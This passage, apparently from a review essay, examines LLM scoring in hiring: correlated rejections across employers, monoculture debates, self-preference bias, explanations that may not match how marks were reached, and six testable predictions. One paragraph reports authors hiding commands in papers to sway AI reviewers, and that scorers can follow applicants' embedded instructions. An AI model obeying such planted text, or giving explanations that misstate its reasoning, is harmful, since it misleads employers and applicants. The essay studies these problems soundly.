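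Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate, about 3% would have received none. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. The researchers then had the company's software score 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so nobody was unemployable by this measure. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications, not 10, to be almost certain of one recommendation.

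Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections looked independent. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the earlier researchers designed their applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in suitability, so careful judges working separately would also reject some of the same people. The data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from the shared software.

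Even if employers use different LLMs, an applicant rejected by one may not get a second chance from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. In a hiring simulation, 20 firms used randomly chosen LLMs to score applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for all the firms, because every firm was filling the same kind of job.

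Hedden and Raghavan dispute that this leaves more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. When the top candidate takes the first job, the next employer hires the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that shared algorithms pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. Simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support these arguments. When all firms used one LLM, applicants with offers had several to choose from and ended up in jobs they liked more. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared an LLM, but raised it sevenfold when they chose at random. Sharing a model therefore reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications.

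When employers share a model, this can also affect what applicants believe. Ten rejections by employers with the same model are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, like the repeated hourly readings in the TikTok audit. An applicant who doesn't know this may conclude that the whole labour market has rejected them and stop looking. A tip about how to score well has the same effect at every employer using the model, whether the tip is right or wrong.

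Shared models could also help applicants learn. Someone who sends two versions of a CV to employers with the same model gets the kind of repeated feedback that couriers get and most applicants lack. For this to work, the applicant must know which employers share a model, and the system must rescore each application, which pymetrics did not do within the 330 days. A notice naming the supplier would therefore be more useful than one with only the words "we use AI".

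Shared software also complicates audits. Across all pymetrics positions, the selection rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the usual warning level of 80%. Bommasani and colleagues found that about one in ten positions, taken separately, fell below 80% by a statistically reliable margin. New York's guidance allows auditors to pool a supplier's data from several employers, so the high ratios in the city's published audits could hide similar cases.

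### Explanations that may not be true

Gig workers complained that they had only a machine to deal with. An LLM can answer questions, but its answer need not describe how it reached a mark. While preparing their caption experiment, Almog and colleagues asked ChatGPT to justify its grades. When it graded three criteria at once, it sometimes gave all of them the same mark and the same justification. Grading each criterion separately solved the problem, but an applicant could not tell which method an employer used.

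An employer can also mislead people without lying. A company that instructed GPT-4o to ignore who wrote a résumé could truthfully tell applicants about that instruction, yet the model would still strongly favour its own text. Asking the scorer to write an example answer is also an unreliable way to learn what it rewards. In the cover-letter study, GPT-4o-mini's letters matched the job adverts more closely than any other model's did, but when it judged letters, it rewarded that match less than any other model did.

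Employers can check a system's explanations because rescoring an application takes little effort. If the system attributes a rejection to a missing certificate, the employer can add the certificate to a copy of the application and score it again. If the result doesn't change, the explanation was wrong. This test would also produce the kind of reason that the EU's Court of Justice recommended.

A scorer that follows written instructions can also follow instructions written by the applicant it is scoring. Some authors have hidden commands in academic papers to influence AI reviewers. In *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, Gans (2025) uses an economic model and finds that such manipulation can improve welfare only while the AI judge is weak.

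### What better judges could offer

Employers currently know little about freelancers' ability, which leaves room for better AI scorers to help. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the details on a freelancer's profile, such as reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, and that employers would pay $52 more for a worker who was one standard deviation more able. If an AI interviewer or a marked work sample revealed more of that ability, able workers who lost their written signal could stand out again. Newcomers would gain most, because they don't have a reputation score yet.

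More capable scorers could also read applications that people now ignore. The average job in Cui and colleagues' data attracted about 50 bids, listed by reputation, and few employers would study them all. The AI voice interviews in the Philippines suggest that conversation can bring out useful information, although recruiters still made the decisions. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms that used the latest models were the most likely to hire the applicants human raters had scored highest, despite the models' shared errors.

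A capable scorer might even be easier to understand, since people can predict a complex algorithm if it applies a familiar concept much as they would. If a scorer recognises good work roughly as a client would, people would naturally assume that it rewards good work, and they would be right without knowing its weights. Hedden and Raghavan add that one shared algorithm is easier to examine for discrimination than many employers' separate methods.

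Modest evidence suggests that effort can still help. Cui and colleagues found that a freelancer who spent one standard deviation longer editing an AI draft had a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. The same freelancer may have edited more when a job suited them, so the editing may explain only part of the difference.

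The optimistic case requires that the scorer reward substance over polish and that people believe it does. Greater capability alone ensures neither, and the résumé studies cast doubt on the first. Applicants who still spend their time on keywords will not improve much, even if the scorer rewards improvement.

### Findings that may depend on a cold machine

The AI assessment effect is the least likely to carry over unchanged, because it depends on people believing that an AI cares little about feelings. Someone who discusses personal problems with a chatbot every day may no longer believe that. Freelancers' resentment of "copy and paste answers" may fade if the scorer can hold a real conversation, but it may grow if the conversation never changes a decision.

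Other findings depend less on what people think machines are like. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, people were reacting to ChatGPT, not to a rigid algorithm. Creators drop topics and couriers accept bad orders because they fear losing income, which they could lose just as easily under a more capable scorer. People should also still want to learn hidden rules from each other, because they would be even less able to work out the rules of a model with billions of parameters on their own.

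The studies of gaming costs and self-preference are more useful for their pattern than for their numbers. The cost estimates are specific to phones and 2018-style credit scores, and the early self-preference figures come from models that companies have since replaced.

### Six predictions

Each of these predictions holds only under the stated condition, and each could fail.

1. Where most applicants can generate polished text and scorers can't tell who wrote it, scorers will rely less on writing and more on records that are hard to generate, such as work history. The Freelancer.com studies support this directly. It deserves high confidence for online freelancing and moderate confidence elsewhere. A market with widespread AI writing in which tailored letters predicted replies as well as before would refute it.

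2. If many employers use one model, or models that judge alike, applicants in different industries will adopt the same tips and their applications will become more alike. The evidence for overlapping rejections is moderate, but none of these studies measured whether behaviour converges, so confidence in that part should be low. Researchers could compare applications to employers that share a supplier with applications to similar employers that don't. If the first group grew no more alike over time, the prediction would be wrong.

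3. Once people regard AI judges as able to value feeling and intuition, they will stop playing those qualities down, but will keep adjusting to whatever they think the AI rewards. The writing exercises in the AI-assessment experiments make this moderately likely. If regular users of conversational assistants still leaned towards analysis as much as the original participants did, it would fail.

4. Scorers that combine many signals will turn effort from gaming to improvement only if AI tools can't raise all the signals together and people know which improvements count. Support comes from the model of five tests and, indirectly, from the Kenyan finding that some behaviours are much harder to change than others. Confidence should be low, because nobody has tested it on people's real work. A freelance platform could randomly score some sellers on reviews alone and others on reviews plus checked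 work samples, and tell both groups what counts. The prediction would fail if AI tools could not fake the samples and independent judges still found no improvement in the second group's work.

5. When people know that a scorer reads wide-ranging records but not what it looks for, they will avoid more lawful behaviour than they would under a narrow scorer. The Swiss and Kazakh experiments found small effects from mere reminders of surveillance, and some Germans hesitated to switch banks because of their credit score. The direction is fairly likely, but the size is anyone's guess. An employer could tell one random group of potential applicants that its AI reads only their application, and another that it also reads their public posts. If the second group deleted no more posts and applied just as often, the evidence would count against the prediction.

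6. People who can't check a conversational scorer's explanation will act on it even when it is wrong. In Bauer and Gill's experiment, behaviour moved towards false scores, which makes this moderately likely, although a score is not the same as a reason. In a mock assessment, researchers could give some people accurate reasons, some people false ones and the rest none. If those with false reasons changed the feature the scorer had named no more than those with no reasons did, the prediction would be wrong.
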